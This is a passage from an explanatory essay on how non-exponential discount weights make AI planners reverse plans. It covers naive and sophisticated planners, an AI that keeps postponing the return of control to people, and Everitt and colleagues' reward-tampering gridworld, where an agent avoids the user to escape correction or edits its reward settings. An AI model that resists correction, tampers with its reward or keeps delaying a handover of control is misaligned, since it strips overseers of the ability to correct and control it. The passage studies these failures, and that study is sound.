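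The result doesn't depend on the exponential distribution. Let S(t) be the probability, judged in year 0, that people still have their power in year t. If they still have it in year s, the probability that they will also have it in year t is S(t)/S(s). Dividing by S(s) rescales every later weight equally, whatever the shape of S. (If the AI's own actions change the risk, the risk belongs in its model of the world rather than in its weights.)

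Resetting hyperbolic weights can't be justified by supposing that the danger changes unpredictably and the AI learns nothing from a safe year, because the weights would then be exponential. If a new rate were drawn each year from the same distribution, with k = 1, the chance of getting through any year would be 1/2, and the weights would be 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The transfer would be worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 in year 0, so the AI would never start it.

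So an unknown risk of permanent loss causes reversals only when someone makes a mistake, but the mistake is easy to make. A designer could derive 1/(1 + kd) from the risk and write the formula into the objective as a fixed rule, so that the AI never updates k. Or a developer could replace one AI with another that has the same original beliefs and no record of the safe years. The new AI would estimate the risk to be as high as its predecessor did at the beginning, and might cancel projects that its predecessor had good reason to continue.

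### Official discount schedules

Some governments also appraise public projects using discount rates that are lower for more distant years. In 2003, for example, the UK Treasury adopted a schedule of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75, and lower rates after that.

A well-known argument for declining rates comes from the economist Martin Weitzman. As Millner and Heal describe it in their 2014 paper, Weitzman collected opinions about the right constant rate, treated them as uncertain estimates of a single true rate, and averaged the discount factors they implied. Suppose half the opinions are 1% and half are 5%. The average factors imply a rate of about 3% for the first year, but only about 1.1% between years 100 and 101. By then the factor for the 5% opinion is close to zero, so almost all of the average comes from the 1% opinion.

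Millner and Heal relay an objection by Freeman and Groom, who argue that such opinions mix tastes with beliefs. One economist may recommend a high rate because they care less about future people, and another because they expect future people to be much richer. Disagreement about economic growth resembles uncertainty about a risk, and an AI that adjusts as evidence about growth accumulates is following its original policy. Disagreement about how much future people matter resembles the disagreement between Ana and Ben, which time does not settle. A single declining schedule can contain both kinds of disagreement, and it is impossible to tell from the schedule alone how much of the decline comes from each.

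Millner and Heal use a survey that asked economists who had published on discounting to recommend a pure rate of time preference, which is the discount on wellbeing itself and leaves out economic growth. The 180 responses varied widely. This is a disagreement about values, so an AI that averaged the discount weights implied by the responses would have declining rates even if everyone agreed on every forecast.

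Whatever its origin, a schedule reverses plans only if its years are counted afresh from each new decision, as when a government applies the same table from the date of each appraisal. Suppose an AI uses the UK schedule this way to decide whether to give up 100 units of human control in year 40 for 103.2 units in year 41. In year 0, the extra year falls in the 3% band, so the later units are worth 103.2/1.03, or about 100.2, units in year 40, and the AI plans to wait. From year 11 onward, the extra year falls in the 3.5% band, so the later units are worth only about 99.7, and the AI changes its plan. An AI that fixed the schedule to calendar years would keep its original plan. Even when the count restarts, this choice reverses only if waiting yields between 3% and 3.5%.

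Official rates are also a doubtful guide to how an AI should weigh human power. They partly reflect the idea that an extra pound matters less to richer people. Heitzig and Potham's metric already accounts for the equivalent effect through the parameter η, which makes extra power count for less in periods when people have plenty of it. A designer who also copied an official rate could discount twice for the same reason.

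A designer worried about the very long term might go further than a declining discount rate. Ekeland and colleagues analyse a criterion that the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed for sustainable development. It adds an ordinary exponentially weighted total to a separate term for the level at which things eventually settle, and that level keeps its weight however distant it is.

This protects the far future in the AI's plans, but an AI that replans may not follow through. Suppose the exponential part uses γ = 0.9, and each unit of the final level of human control adds 2 to the score. In year 50, the AI will be able to give people 12 extra units of control for one year, at the cost of 1 unit in every later year. Judged in year 50, the exponential part gains 12 − 9 = 3 and the final-level term loses 2, so the trade is worth +1. Judged in year 0, the gain of 3 shrinks to about 0.015, while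 the loss is still 2. The AI therefore plans to refuse through year 46, but from year 47 onward it plans to accept. If similar offers keep coming up, the AI could repeatedly reduce long-term human control despite always planning to protect it in the distant future.

### Windows that move with the AI

A look-ahead window like the one in receding-horizon control also gives an AI sliding, non-exponential weights, unless its designer adds an estimate of what lies beyond the window.

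Suppose a flood in year 5 will cut people off from part of a city unless an AI strengthens a levee first. Keeping access is worth 10 units of human control in year 5. The work disrupts people's lives, which reduces human control by 2 units if the AI does it in year 0 and by 6 units if it waits. The AI counts the current year and the next three years fully, and ignores later years.

In year 0, the AI knows about the flood, but its objective counts the cost of the levee work and gives the flood no weight, so its best plan is to leave the levee alone. In year 2, the flood enters the window and the AI does the work. The project then adds 4 units instead of the 8 that were available in year 0.

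An AI with a short window can still be consistent. Suppose there is no flood, and the levee instead opens up new land five years after the AI finishes the work, whenever that is. The benefit lies outside the window whenever the AI could start, so the AI never does the work and never changes its mind. It is short-sighted, but a test for reversals would not detect the problem. In the flood example, the window reverses the plan because the benefit has a fixed date, which comes closer as the AI waits.

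Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment measure also covers a fixed number of future steps, n. Whether this causes reversals depends on how an AI uses the measure. If the AI scores every situation by the person's n-step empowerment there and adds up the scores of future periods with exponential weights, the n-step limit is part of the metric. A given situation then gets the same score whenever the AI evaluates it, so plans stay consistent. The factor γ_h in Heitzig and Potham's measure is also part of the metric and does not cause reversals either. But if the AI takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next step, it is planning with a window of one step.

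Adding an estimate of what happens after the window can remove the problem. If the AI uses exponential weights inside the window, and the estimate correctly values everything after it with the same weights, the AI chooses the same plan as it would with no window. An accurate estimate is hard to make, especially for slow changes in people's power that the AI has never observed from start to finish.

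### Weights learned from people

An AI could also learn its weights from the people it serves. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what someone does and infers what they want. Most such systems assume that the person discounts exponentially and chooses well apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model in which people may have false beliefs and discount hyperbolically.

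Evans and colleagues tested their model on simulated people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. In one test, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. Under a model that assumes consistent choices, the person prefers donuts and the cafe visit is noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. It can explain the donut shop visits as giving in to temptation when the shop is close by.

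Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour. The participants first saw two episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. One group then saw the walker head for the cafe but end up at a donut shop near the route. The other group saw the walker take a longer route that avoided the donut shop. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker had given in to temptation in the first case and had avoided it in the second.

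A model like this estimates both how much the person values each outcome and how they weigh outcomes over time. If an AI copies the time weights into its own objective, it acquires sliding hyperbolic weights, and its plans can reverse. The AI could instead copy only what people value and combine it with exponential weights, but it may be impossible to separate what people value from how they weigh time.

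Suppose someone who is offered an evening course or a paid evening job usually takes the job. The AI knows that the job is worth 3 to them now and that they give next year half the weight of this year. They might value the evenings on the course at 2 and the qualification at nothing. Or they might value the evenings at nothing and the qualification, which they would receive next year, at 4. Either way, the course is worth 2 to them today, so both explanations predict the same choices, even if the person sometimes picks the worse option by mistake.

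An AI that gives next year a weight of 0.9 needs to know which explanation is right, because the job is better under the first (3 to 2) and the course is better under the second (3.6 to 3). The AI could not find out by watching the person make the same choice again, even a thousand times.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. Their strongest result covers nearly every environment in which all tasks end, requiring only that the person's choices can change the likelihood of at least one situation other than the final one. If the person and the AI disagree about how much the next period counts relative to the present, then for any values the person might have, there are other values that would lead the person to behave identically but would call for different behaviour from the AI. This is true even if the AI has unlimited data and knows the person's weights exactly.

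The person and the AI may instead agree about the next period but disagree about later ones. For example, a hyperbolic person with k = 1 and an exponential AI with γ = 0.5 both give the next period a weight of 1/2. For such cases, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in some environments.

These theorems concern what we can infer from behaviour in a single environment alone. Evans and colleagues infer more by also assuming in advance which values and biases are plausible. Watching the person in varied circumstances could help too. For example, if they still signed up for a course that gave no qualification, they would probably be enjoying the evenings. But the conclusions then depend on the added assumptions, and 0.59 is not much better than chance.

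Jackson and Yariv warn that researchers who estimate one set of time preferences for a mixed population can find present bias even if every individual is time-consistent. An AI trained on many people's pooled choices could therefore learn declining discount rates that none of them has. Language models are obvious candidates because they learn from text and ratings by very large numbers of people. If a model's answers to questions about money now or later fit a hyperbolic discount curve, it may have learned a real human bias, a blend of different but consistent people's preferences, or a sensible allowance for the risk that promised payments never arrive. Such answers also don't show which weights the model would use as an agent pursuing a long-term objective.

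Heitzig and Potham's approach avoids part of this problem because their AI does not need to know what people value. It does need a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and human inconsistency can enter through that model. Someone who would sign up for the evening course and then drop out has little capability for the goal of qualifying, even if the course is free and well within their ability. The AI would estimate that person's power as lower, and could raise the estimate by making the course shorter or easier to stick with. The person's impatience would affect this estimate, but the AI would still weigh future periods by its own factor γ_r.

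## The naive planner: an AI that does not foresee its own change of plan

The behavior of an AI with sliding, non-exponential weights depends on whether it predicts its own later choices. A naive planner doesn't predict them. It works out the plan that looks best now, takes the first step, and assumes it will carry out the rest.

Skalse and Abate define a policy as naive if, after every possible history, it takes only actions that belong to some best plan, where "best" means best by weights that start afresh at that moment. For tasks that always end, they also give the value that a naive planner attaches to taking action a in situation s:

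Q(s, a) = E[R + max V₁(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. V₁(s′) is the value of everything from s′ onward, with weights that start at w(1) because the AI is still judging from today. The mistake is in the "max", which selects the later behaviour that is best by today's weights, although the AI will choose its later actions by the weights it holds then.

In the grid transfer, the AI in year 0 compares finishing, which is worth +2 once the preparation is done, with cancelling, which is worth 0. It takes the higher value, so it values preparing at −1 + 2 = +1 and prepares. In year 1 it cancels, which leaves people with 1 unit less control than if the AI had done nothing.

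The AI may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that when a task is sure to end, there is always a naive policy that depends only on the current situation, so the AI can follow it without a record of the plans it has dropped. They also prove that under exponential weights, a naive policy is an optimal one. The same planning software can therefore be harmless with one weight function and wasteful with another. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about their mixed policy, which an agent follows if it wrongly believes that it is time-consistent.

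### Postponing a handover forever

Abandoning the transfer cost people 1 unit, once. A naive planner can do much more damage when it is free to put something off.

Suppose an AI runs a city's water system and must eventually hand control back to people. The handover disrupts the service and reduces human control by 10 units in the year it happens. Each year of delay reduces human control by another 3 units in the following year. The AI has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so it gives this year full weight and every later year half weight.

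| Date of handover | Cost as the AI sees it now |
|---|---|
| This year | 10 |
| Next year | 0.5 × (3 + 10) = 6.5 |
| In two years | 0.5 × (3 + 3 + 10) = 8 |

The AI plans to hand over next year. When next year comes, the table is the same, so it plans to hand over the year after, and it never does. After ten years people have lost 30 units because of the delay, three times the loss from the handover itself, and the losses continue. In 2029 the AI still judges 2030 a better date than 2031, and it changes its mind only when 2030 arrives.

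If the handover causes a loss of c and each year of delay adds a loss of k, the AI postpones whenever β(c + k) is less than c. With β = 0.5 and c = 10, it accepts any yearly loss below 10. With β = 0.9 and the same c, it accepts only a yearly loss below about 1.1. But it will accept that smaller loss any number of times, so the total loss is still unlimited.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies this pattern in people who must do a task exactly once and choose each day whether to do it or wait. Naive people put the task off if its costs are immediate, and even a very small bias toward the present can harm them severely. If the rewards are immediate and the costs delayed, they do it too soon. Handing over power usually has immediate costs and delayed benefits, so procrastination is the more likely failure.

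Removing any penalty for the handover would not always help. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step window faces no penalties and still waits forever.

A deadline ends the waiting, but the AI may still wait until the last moment. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes a task that costs 1 on Thursday, c on Friday and c² on Saturday. Suppose c is 1.5 and the agent counts present costs double, which is equivalent to β = 0.5. On Thursday, acting now counts as 2 and acting on Friday counts as 1.5, so the agent waits. On Friday the figures are 3 and 2.25, so it waits again and does the task on Saturday at a cost of 2.25 instead of 1. With ten such delays instead of two, the cost would be about 58. The paper contrasts this exponential growth with tasks that have rewards but no costs, where a naive agent that counts the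 present double always gets at least half of the best possible total. That guarantee covers quasi-hyperbolic weights and doesn't extend to Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which collects nothing.

### More options and a little foresight

Offering a naive AI a better option can leave people worse off. Suppose the AI has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and can make a partial handover that takes 2 units from people this year and gives them 3 units in every later year. Doing this now is worth 11.5 to the AI and doing it next year is worth 11.25, so it acts at once.

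The AI could also make a full handover, which takes away 10 units at first and then gives people 5 units a year. The AI values this at 12.5 if it happens now and 15.75 if it happens next year, which is more than any other option on the list. Each year, the AI therefore plans a full handover for the following year, so no handover ever happens.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, explain that the agent picks its task by long-run net benefit, but whether it ever does the task depends on how the immediate effort compares with what it would lose by a short delay. Raising the stakes may not get the task done, since more important goals can prompt more ambitious plans, which take more effort to begin.

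A capable AI might notice after a few years that it keeps missing its own dates, yet continue to miss them because it recognizes only part of the problem. O'Donoghue and Rabin also model this partial naivety, in which an agent knows that it will be biased toward the present but underestimates by how much. Suppose the water-system AI has a true β of 0.5 and predicts that its β will be 0.55 from next year onward. With β = 0.55, it would tolerate a delay of two years but not three, so it expects to hand over on one of a series of dates three years apart. When such a date arrives, handing over costs 10 and waiting for the next date seems to cost 0.5 × (9 + 10) = 9.5. The AI therefore waits, and does the same three years later.

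The AI still never hands over, even though the error in that forecast is only 0.05. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that any amount of naivety, however small, causes severe procrastination in some situation, although in any particular situation it takes some minimum amount. An AI that forecasts its own behavior with full accuracy does hand over eventually, as the next section explains.

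### Can someone exploit a naive AI?

A well-known objection to inconsistent preferences is that a trader could profit from them without giving anything in return. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example of a preference reversal that would make this possible, using the same weights and amounts as the grid transfer. In period 0, the agent prefers 30 units in period 2 to 16 units in period 1, because their weighted values are 10 and 8. In period 1, it prefers the 16 units, because their weighted value is now 16 and that of the 30 units is 15.

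Suppose people are due to receive the 16 units of control in year 1. In year 0, a trader offers to swap these for the 30 units in year 2, for a fee of 1 unit, and the AI accepts. In year 1, the trader offers to swap back for half a unit, and the AI accepts again. People now have the original 16 units, minus 1.5 units in fees. By the year-0 weights, this is worth 6.75 instead of 8. By the year-1 weights, the second fee is also a pure loss.

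The trader can gain only a limited amount from this trade. The AI would give up at most 2 units for the first swap and 1 for the second, and the trader needs a new pair of options each time, with values close enough to cause a reversal. The trader must also be able to supply human control in future years, which is harder than supplying money. However, a naive AI can lose even without a trader, as it does in the grid transfer.

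A better reply is that the trader profits because the AI wrongly predicts what it will do later. An AI that foresaw the second swap would see no point in paying for the first. So the argument counts against naive planning more than against inconsistent preferences in themselves.

Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that time-inconsistent preferences are not irrational as economists define rationality. That definition requires an agent to have complete, transitive and reflexive preferences and to take the actions that maximise its utility. An agent can meet these conditions at every date and still disagree with its earlier self. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this with two people who want different things, which doesn't make either of them irrational.

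This argument defends the preferences but not the naive planner. In year 0 of the grid transfer, doing nothing is worth 0 and preparing leads to an outcome worth −1, by the AI's own weights at the time. The AI prepares anyway because it is wrong about what it will do next, so it fails to maximise even its present utility. People who have lost 1.5 units of control to a trader also have little reason to care whether the AI was formally rational.

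### Why a designer might want an AI that ignores its later changes

Naive planning has one attraction for safety, because an AI that takes no account of future changes to its objective has no motive to prevent them.

Suppose someone offers the grid AI a lock that would force it to finish the transfer. In year 0 the AI already assumes that it will finish, so it sees no value in the lock. The same reasoning applies when people change the objective by correcting a mistake in it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses that case.

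Everitt and colleagues consider agents that judge possible futures by their current reward function. If people can update the reward function, such an agent may pursue one objective today and another tomorrow, so its behaviour can be time-inconsistent whatever its weights. They distinguish agents that take this into account when planning from agents that ignore it. An agent that ignores it chooses each action as though it would control all its later actions and keep its present reward function.

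Everitt and colleagues use a running example of a gridworld in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on other squares that change the reward settings directly. The researchers work out what an optimal agent of each type would do.

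- An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives changes the settings so that both objects earn reward, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its current reward function and takes future changes into account keeps away from the user and the settings, and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that uses its current reward function and ignores future changes does not avoid the user and leaves the settings alone. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

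The agent that plans ahead avoids the user because it now wants rocks, and the correction would make it stop collecting them. The agent that ignores changes does not consider the correction when it plans. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, given two assumptions. The reward function must not directly affect the world, and the rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on what the reward function later becomes. The first assumption could fail, for example, if others can inspect the AI's objective, because the AI might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

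An AI that ignores future changes has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to protect people's ability to correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its reward function against accidents or that it lets the user change it. Such an AI would not try to prevent a fault from corrupting its objective. It could also disable the channel people use to correct it, if that were a convenient way to do something else.

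Some training methods may produce one design or the other without anyone intending it. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available actions afterward, while SARSA uses the actions the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning agents may ignore future changes and that some versions of SARSA may take them into account.

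None of this is a reason to choose hyperbolic weights. An AI with exponential weights can also ignore future corrections, as the agent that gathers diamonds does, without endlessly postponing its plans or reversing them merely because time has passed. But if an AI already has non-exponential weights, the argument is a reason to be cautious about making it better at foreseeing its own reversals, because an AI that foresees them has a motive to prevent them, perhaps by modifying itself.

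### Announcements that people can't rely on

People have to plan around what an AI says it will do. A naive AI can mislead them even when it reports its plans honestly, because it does not foresee that it will later change those plans.

The water-system AI announces every year that it will hand over next year. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the same costs would lead it to announce every year that it will hand over in three years. In 2027 it would say 2030, and in 2028 it would say 2031. This looks like an ordinary project running late, and people could take several years to realise that the handover will never happen. Meanwhile they might train operators whose skills fade before anyone needs them, or let an alternative arrangement lapse.

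People who know the AI's weights can protect themselves by running the planner on a simulated 2028, then on a simulated 2029, and seeing what it does in each year. This would show straight away that the handover keeps moving. The AI's stated plan would not show this, because it contains only what the AI, judging from today, would like to do later.

It may also be possible to get accurate forecasts from the AI itself. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, the agent that ignores changes can still know about them, as long as it chooses its actions as though they would not happen. A designer could in principle build a system that plans this way but has a separate component that forecasts its behaviour for the people who depend on it. The forecasts would have to stay out of the planning, or the AI would act on them and lose the indifference that made the design attractive.

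Indifference to correction also makes the delays easier to fix, because people who notice the pattern can change the AI's objective or order the handover themselves. But this works only if they notice and can still step in, and each year that the AI puts off returning power may leave them less able to do either. Unreliable plans therefore seem a serious drawback for a handover, even if the AI is indifferent to correction.

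### A hyperbolic agent from 2019

Most reasoning about naive agents is theoretical, but researchers have built learning agents with hyperbolic weights. The best-known example is in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019).

Standard reinforcement learning relies on exponential weights because they let an agent compute the value of a situation from the value of the next one. Fedus and colleagues kept this advantage by having the agent learn a separate value for each action under each of several discount factors. The agent then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these values. The method works because averaging exponential weights can give hyperbolic ones, as it did for the population with evenly spread discount factors.

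Whether this agent counts as naive depends on what the separate values assume about its later actions. Fedus and colleagues prove that the weighted sum gives the correct hyperbolic value if every value describes the same policy. But they learn the values with Q-learning, which in its standard form assumes that the agent will take the best actions later. Which actions are best depends on the discount factor, so the values can assume different sequences of later actions, only one of which the agent can carry out.

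In the grid transfer, the values for discount factors above 0.53 assume that the AI will finish, and those for lower factors assume that it will cancel. An agent that averages these values over all factors between 0 and 1 puts the value of preparing at about +1.76. Skalse and Abate's naive planner puts it at +1, because it imagines a single future. Both agents prepare in year 0 and cancel in year 1. If the gain were 25 instead of 30, the naive planner would never start, but the averaging agent would value preparing at about +0.43, start, and then cancel. So in this example the averaging agent is naive in the ordinary sense of not foreseeing its change of plan, and more optimistic than the formal definition requires.

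The experiments could not reveal this because they gave the agent no chance to reverse its decision. In Pathworld, the environment that Fedus and colleagues designed to test hyperbolic values, the agent chooses once among paths, where longer paths carry larger rewards and more risk of dying on the way. It then continues until it reaches the end or dies. The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths more accurately than exponential agents did, although an exponential agent with γ = 0.975 chose the same best path.

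Fedus and colleagues also tested the method on Atari video games. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 games. They also built a version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single exponential factor, and it did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning several values at once, which helps the agent represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic weights.

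The later paper *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) also gives an agent several discount factors, but each value is based on the policy the agent is actually using. A small network learns how much weight to give each factor in each situation, aiming to predict total undiscounted reward. Trained on three gridworld tasks in succession, the agent earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, comparable to the best agents with a single discount factor.

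Samiei and colleagues measured rewards and learned weights, so their results don't show whether the agent ever reverses a plan. The agent could do so, because the mix of factors changes from one situation to the next. But its method of valuing actions would correct the naive planner's mistake in the grid transfer. If the AI is going to cancel in year 1, preparing only loses 1 unit, so all of its values for preparing would be −1.

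## The sophisticated planner: an AI that plans around its later choices

A sophisticated planner can have the same weights as a naive one, but it correctly predicts its later choices and picks the best present action given them. In the grid transfer, it works out in year 0 that it would cancel in year 1. If it prepared, people would lose 1 unit and gain nothing, so it never starts. People lose nothing, but they also miss a transfer that the AI values at +1 in year 0.

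Strotz called this approach consistent planning. The task is to find the best plan among those that the agent "will actually follow" (quoted in Hernández and Possamaï, 2021, *Me, myself and I*).

### A game between successive selves

Economists usually treat consistent planning as a game. The agent at each date is a separate player, or "self", who chooses only that date's action and judges the outcome by the weights it holds at that date.

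Skalse and Abate define a policy π as sophisticated if, after every possible history h, it takes only actions a that maximise

Q(h, a) = E[R₀ + w(1)·R₁ + w(2)·R₂ + …]

Here R₀ is the immediate reward, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the later rewards if the AI takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The weights restart at h, as a naive planner's do, but the later rewards come from following π rather than the plan that looks best now.

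Game theorists call such a policy a subgame perfect equilibrium. No self can do better, judged by its own weights, by changing only its own action. This must hold even after histories that the policy would never produce. The grid AI never reaches the point of cancelling the transfer, but it has to predict that it would cancel in order to decide not to start.

If a task has a last date, the AI can find a sophisticated policy by backward induction. Hu and Zhou (2024) set out the procedure in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*:

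1. Find the best action for every situation that could arise in the last period.
2. Go back one period and find the best action for every situation there, by that period's weights, holding the last period's actions fixed.
3. Keep going back, treating all later actions as settled, until the present.

In the grid transfer, the AI settles year 1 first (cancel) and then year 0 (don't start).

As the AI plans backward from one period to the previous one, it has to keep track of the actions it predicts, because a single score for them is not enough. If the gain in year 2 were 35, finishing would be worth −16 + 17.5 = +1.5 in year 1. An exponential planner could multiply that score by γ and use the result in year 0. A hyperbolic planner that multiplied it by next year's weight of 1/2 would value the whole plan at −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and refuse to start. But the planner should start, because weighing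 every year from year 0 gives −1 − 8 + 11.67 = +2.67.

### Four possible handover dates

The water-system AI never hands over if it is naive. If handing over causes a loss of 10 units, each year of delay causes a loss of 3, and the AI gives every later year half weight, it estimates the total loss from waiting n years as 0.5(10 + 3n).

| Years until the handover | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
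| Cost as the AI sees it now | 10 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 |

The AI would rather wait up to three years than act now, but it would rather act now than wait four, so the handover dates in a sophisticated policy must be exactly four years apart. If they were three years apart, the AI would let each one pass and wait for the next. If they were five years apart, it would act a year after a missed date instead of waiting four more years.

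There are therefore four equilibria without randomisation, with the handover in year 0, 1, 2 or 3. People lose 10, 13, 16 or 19 units respectively, including the loss from delay. The later handover dates in each equilibrium are never used, but they give the AI a reason to act on the first. An AI due to hand over in year 2 does so because it would otherwise wait until year 6.

All four are much better for people than waiting forever, but they make the AI hard to predict. Someone could know the AI's weights, the costs and that it plans perfectly, and still not know whether the handover will happen now or in three years.

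Lattimore and Hutter find the same problem in their example of the agent that waits forever for a growing reward. A sophisticated version of that agent has two equilibria. In one, it collects at odd-numbered steps and gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it collects at even-numbered steps and gets 2/3 at step 2. They suggest that the first self can pick the equilibrium it prefers, since it moves first.

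Choosing a favourite equilibrium works only if the AI's later selves don't choose again. In year 0, the water-system AI prefers the schedule that starts in year 1, because the loss seems to be only 6.5. In year 1, it prefers the schedule that starts in year 2 for the same reason. An AI that chooses its favourite equilibrium each time it replans never hands over, just like a naive one. To hand over, it has to keep to one schedule, but its objective doesn't determine which. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use time-consistent weights.

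An AI that ignores the date can't follow any of the four schedules, because it has to treat every year alike. If it were certain to hand over next year, it would prefer to wait, and if it were never going to hand over later, it would prefer to do so now. Its only equilibrium is to hand over with a probability of 30% each year. People then lose 17 units on average, counting from any year in which the AI still has to decide. To the AI, the loss from waiting is 0.5 × (3 + 17) = 10, the same as from handing over now, so it is willing to leave the decision to chance.

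Skalse and Abate construct a similar case, in which an agent can take 1 unit and almost certainly face the same choice again, or set out on a long path toward 100 units. If the agent would always take the 1 unit later, it prefers to set out now, but if it would always set out later, it prefers to take the 1 unit first. A sophisticated policy that uses the same probabilities each time it faces the choice therefore has to randomise.

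A deadline leaves the water-system AI with only one equilibrium, but an earlier deadline can delay the handover. If the AI must hand over by year 20, backward induction gives handover dates of 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, so it hands over immediately. If the deadline is year 19, the dates are 19, 15, 11, 7 and 3, so it waits three years.

People could in principle choose the deadline that produces an immediate handover, but only if they knew the AI's weights precisely. With β = 0.55 instead of 0.5, the dates would be three years apart, and a deadline of year 20 would produce a handover in year 2.

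### Existence and uniqueness

Skalse and Abate prove that if a task has finitely many situations and actions and always ends within a fixed number of steps, it has a sophisticated policy that depends only on the current situation and does not randomise. Their proof uses backward induction. They sort situations by the largest number of steps that could remain, then choose the best action in each, starting with those closest to the end.

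Even in these tasks, ties can produce several sophisticated policies. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate's, an AI with hyperbolic weights (k = 1) can secure half a unit of human control in year 0. If it doesn't, in year 1 it chooses between 1 unit immediately and 2 units in year 2. These options tie in year 1, because the one-year delay halves the weight of the 2 units. But in year 0 they are worth 1/2 and 2/3, so the value of waiting depends on how the AI will break the tie.

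If the AI will later take the 2 units, waiting is better than taking the half unit now. If it will later take the 1 unit, waiting is worth exactly 1/2, so taking the half unit now is also acceptable. Both policies are sophisticated, but tossing a coin between their actions at each step is not, because the coin makes waiting worth 7/12. The AI should then never take the half unit, but it would take it half the time.

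Exponential weights avoid this problem, because two options that tie later also tie now. For other weights, Skalse and Abate propose that the AI choose among tied actions with equal probability, and they prove that this gives a unique policy in every task of this kind. Under this rule, the AI in the example would wait.

An equilibrium is less certain to exist beyond such tasks. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) reports that Peleg and Yaari constructed a simple problem with a fixed end in which no non-random policy based only on the current situation is an equilibrium. Goldman, and later Harris, showed that equilibria still exist if the agent's choices can also depend on what happened earlier. Lattimore and Hutter prove that equilibria exist for tasks that may never end, provided the value still to come shrinks toward zero.

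Hernández and Possamaï mention an example by Tan, Wei and Zhou of a stopping problem that has no equilibrium. In a stopping problem, the agent decides when to end a process, so choosing when to hand over power is a stopping problem too. The water-system example has equilibria, but a designer can't assume that every handover problem will.

Multiple equilibria are common. According to Hernández and Possamaï, Vieille and Weibull showed that in problems without an end date, non-exponential weights usually lead to several solutions with different payoffs. Hernández and Possamaï prove that the solution is unique for one class of continuous-time problems, where the end date is fixed and the agent can influence the direction of events but not the size of the random fluctuations.

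Ekeland and Lazrak study a series of governments that decide how much a country should save. Time is continuous, so no government has an immediate successor. They therefore suppose that each government controls policy for a very short period, and they find the equilibria as that period shrinks to zero. The governments discount with a mixture of two exponential functions, as does an AI that averages Ana's and Ben's weights.

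The country's capital can settle at any level within a range, depending on what each government expects its successors to do. Ekeland and Lazrak narrow the range by selecting the equilibrium that all the governments would agree to use, which is the one with the highest long-run capital. The same test doesn't help with the water system, because each year's AI prefers a handover the following year, and no schedule can satisfy them all.

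### How hard the calculation is

Backward induction takes little computation for a task with a modest number of steps. Kleinberg and colleagues represent a task as a network of situations in which the agent can never return to an earlier one, and show that the time needed to find a sophisticated agent's path grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

Long tasks are much harder. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that discounts exponentially at every date, but with a discount factor that changes over time. This could describe an AI whose developers adjust γ. Gan and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a given first action belongs to some equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if the discount factor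 changes only once, from a positive number to zero.

The hardness result depends on writing the number of steps compactly. An AI that acts once a second for thirty years takes about a billion steps, a number that fits in 30 binary digits. The number of rounds Gan and colleagues' algorithm needs is proportional to the number of situations times the square of the number of steps before the factor settles. In this example, that square is about 10¹⁸. The hardness disappears if we measure difficulty against the number of steps instead of the number of digits. A yearly decision about the water system involves few enough steps for the algorithm to handle easily.

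Approximation can help. Gan and colleagues also look for policies in which no self could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Their method treats the discount factor as constant once it has nearly settled and works backward from that point. Ignoring the distant future would not be enough, because every later self's choice depends on the selves after it.

A naive AI can also become sophisticated by observing itself. In Hu and Zhou's procedure, someone records what a naive agent does in a task. On the next round, the agent assumes at every date that its later selves will behave as recorded, and picks its best action given that assumption. Hu and Zhou prove that in a task with T periods, the agent's behaviour matches the sophisticated policy after at most T − 1 rounds. The grid AI needs only one round, because once it expects to cancel, it doesn't prepare.

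The guarantee relies on the task having an end. In the water-system example without a deadline, the record from the naive round shows that the AI never hands over. Expecting endless delay, the AI hands over at once in the next round, whatever the year. In the following round, it sees from the new record that it would hand over next year, so it waits. The AI alternates between these two policies forever and never finds an equilibrium.

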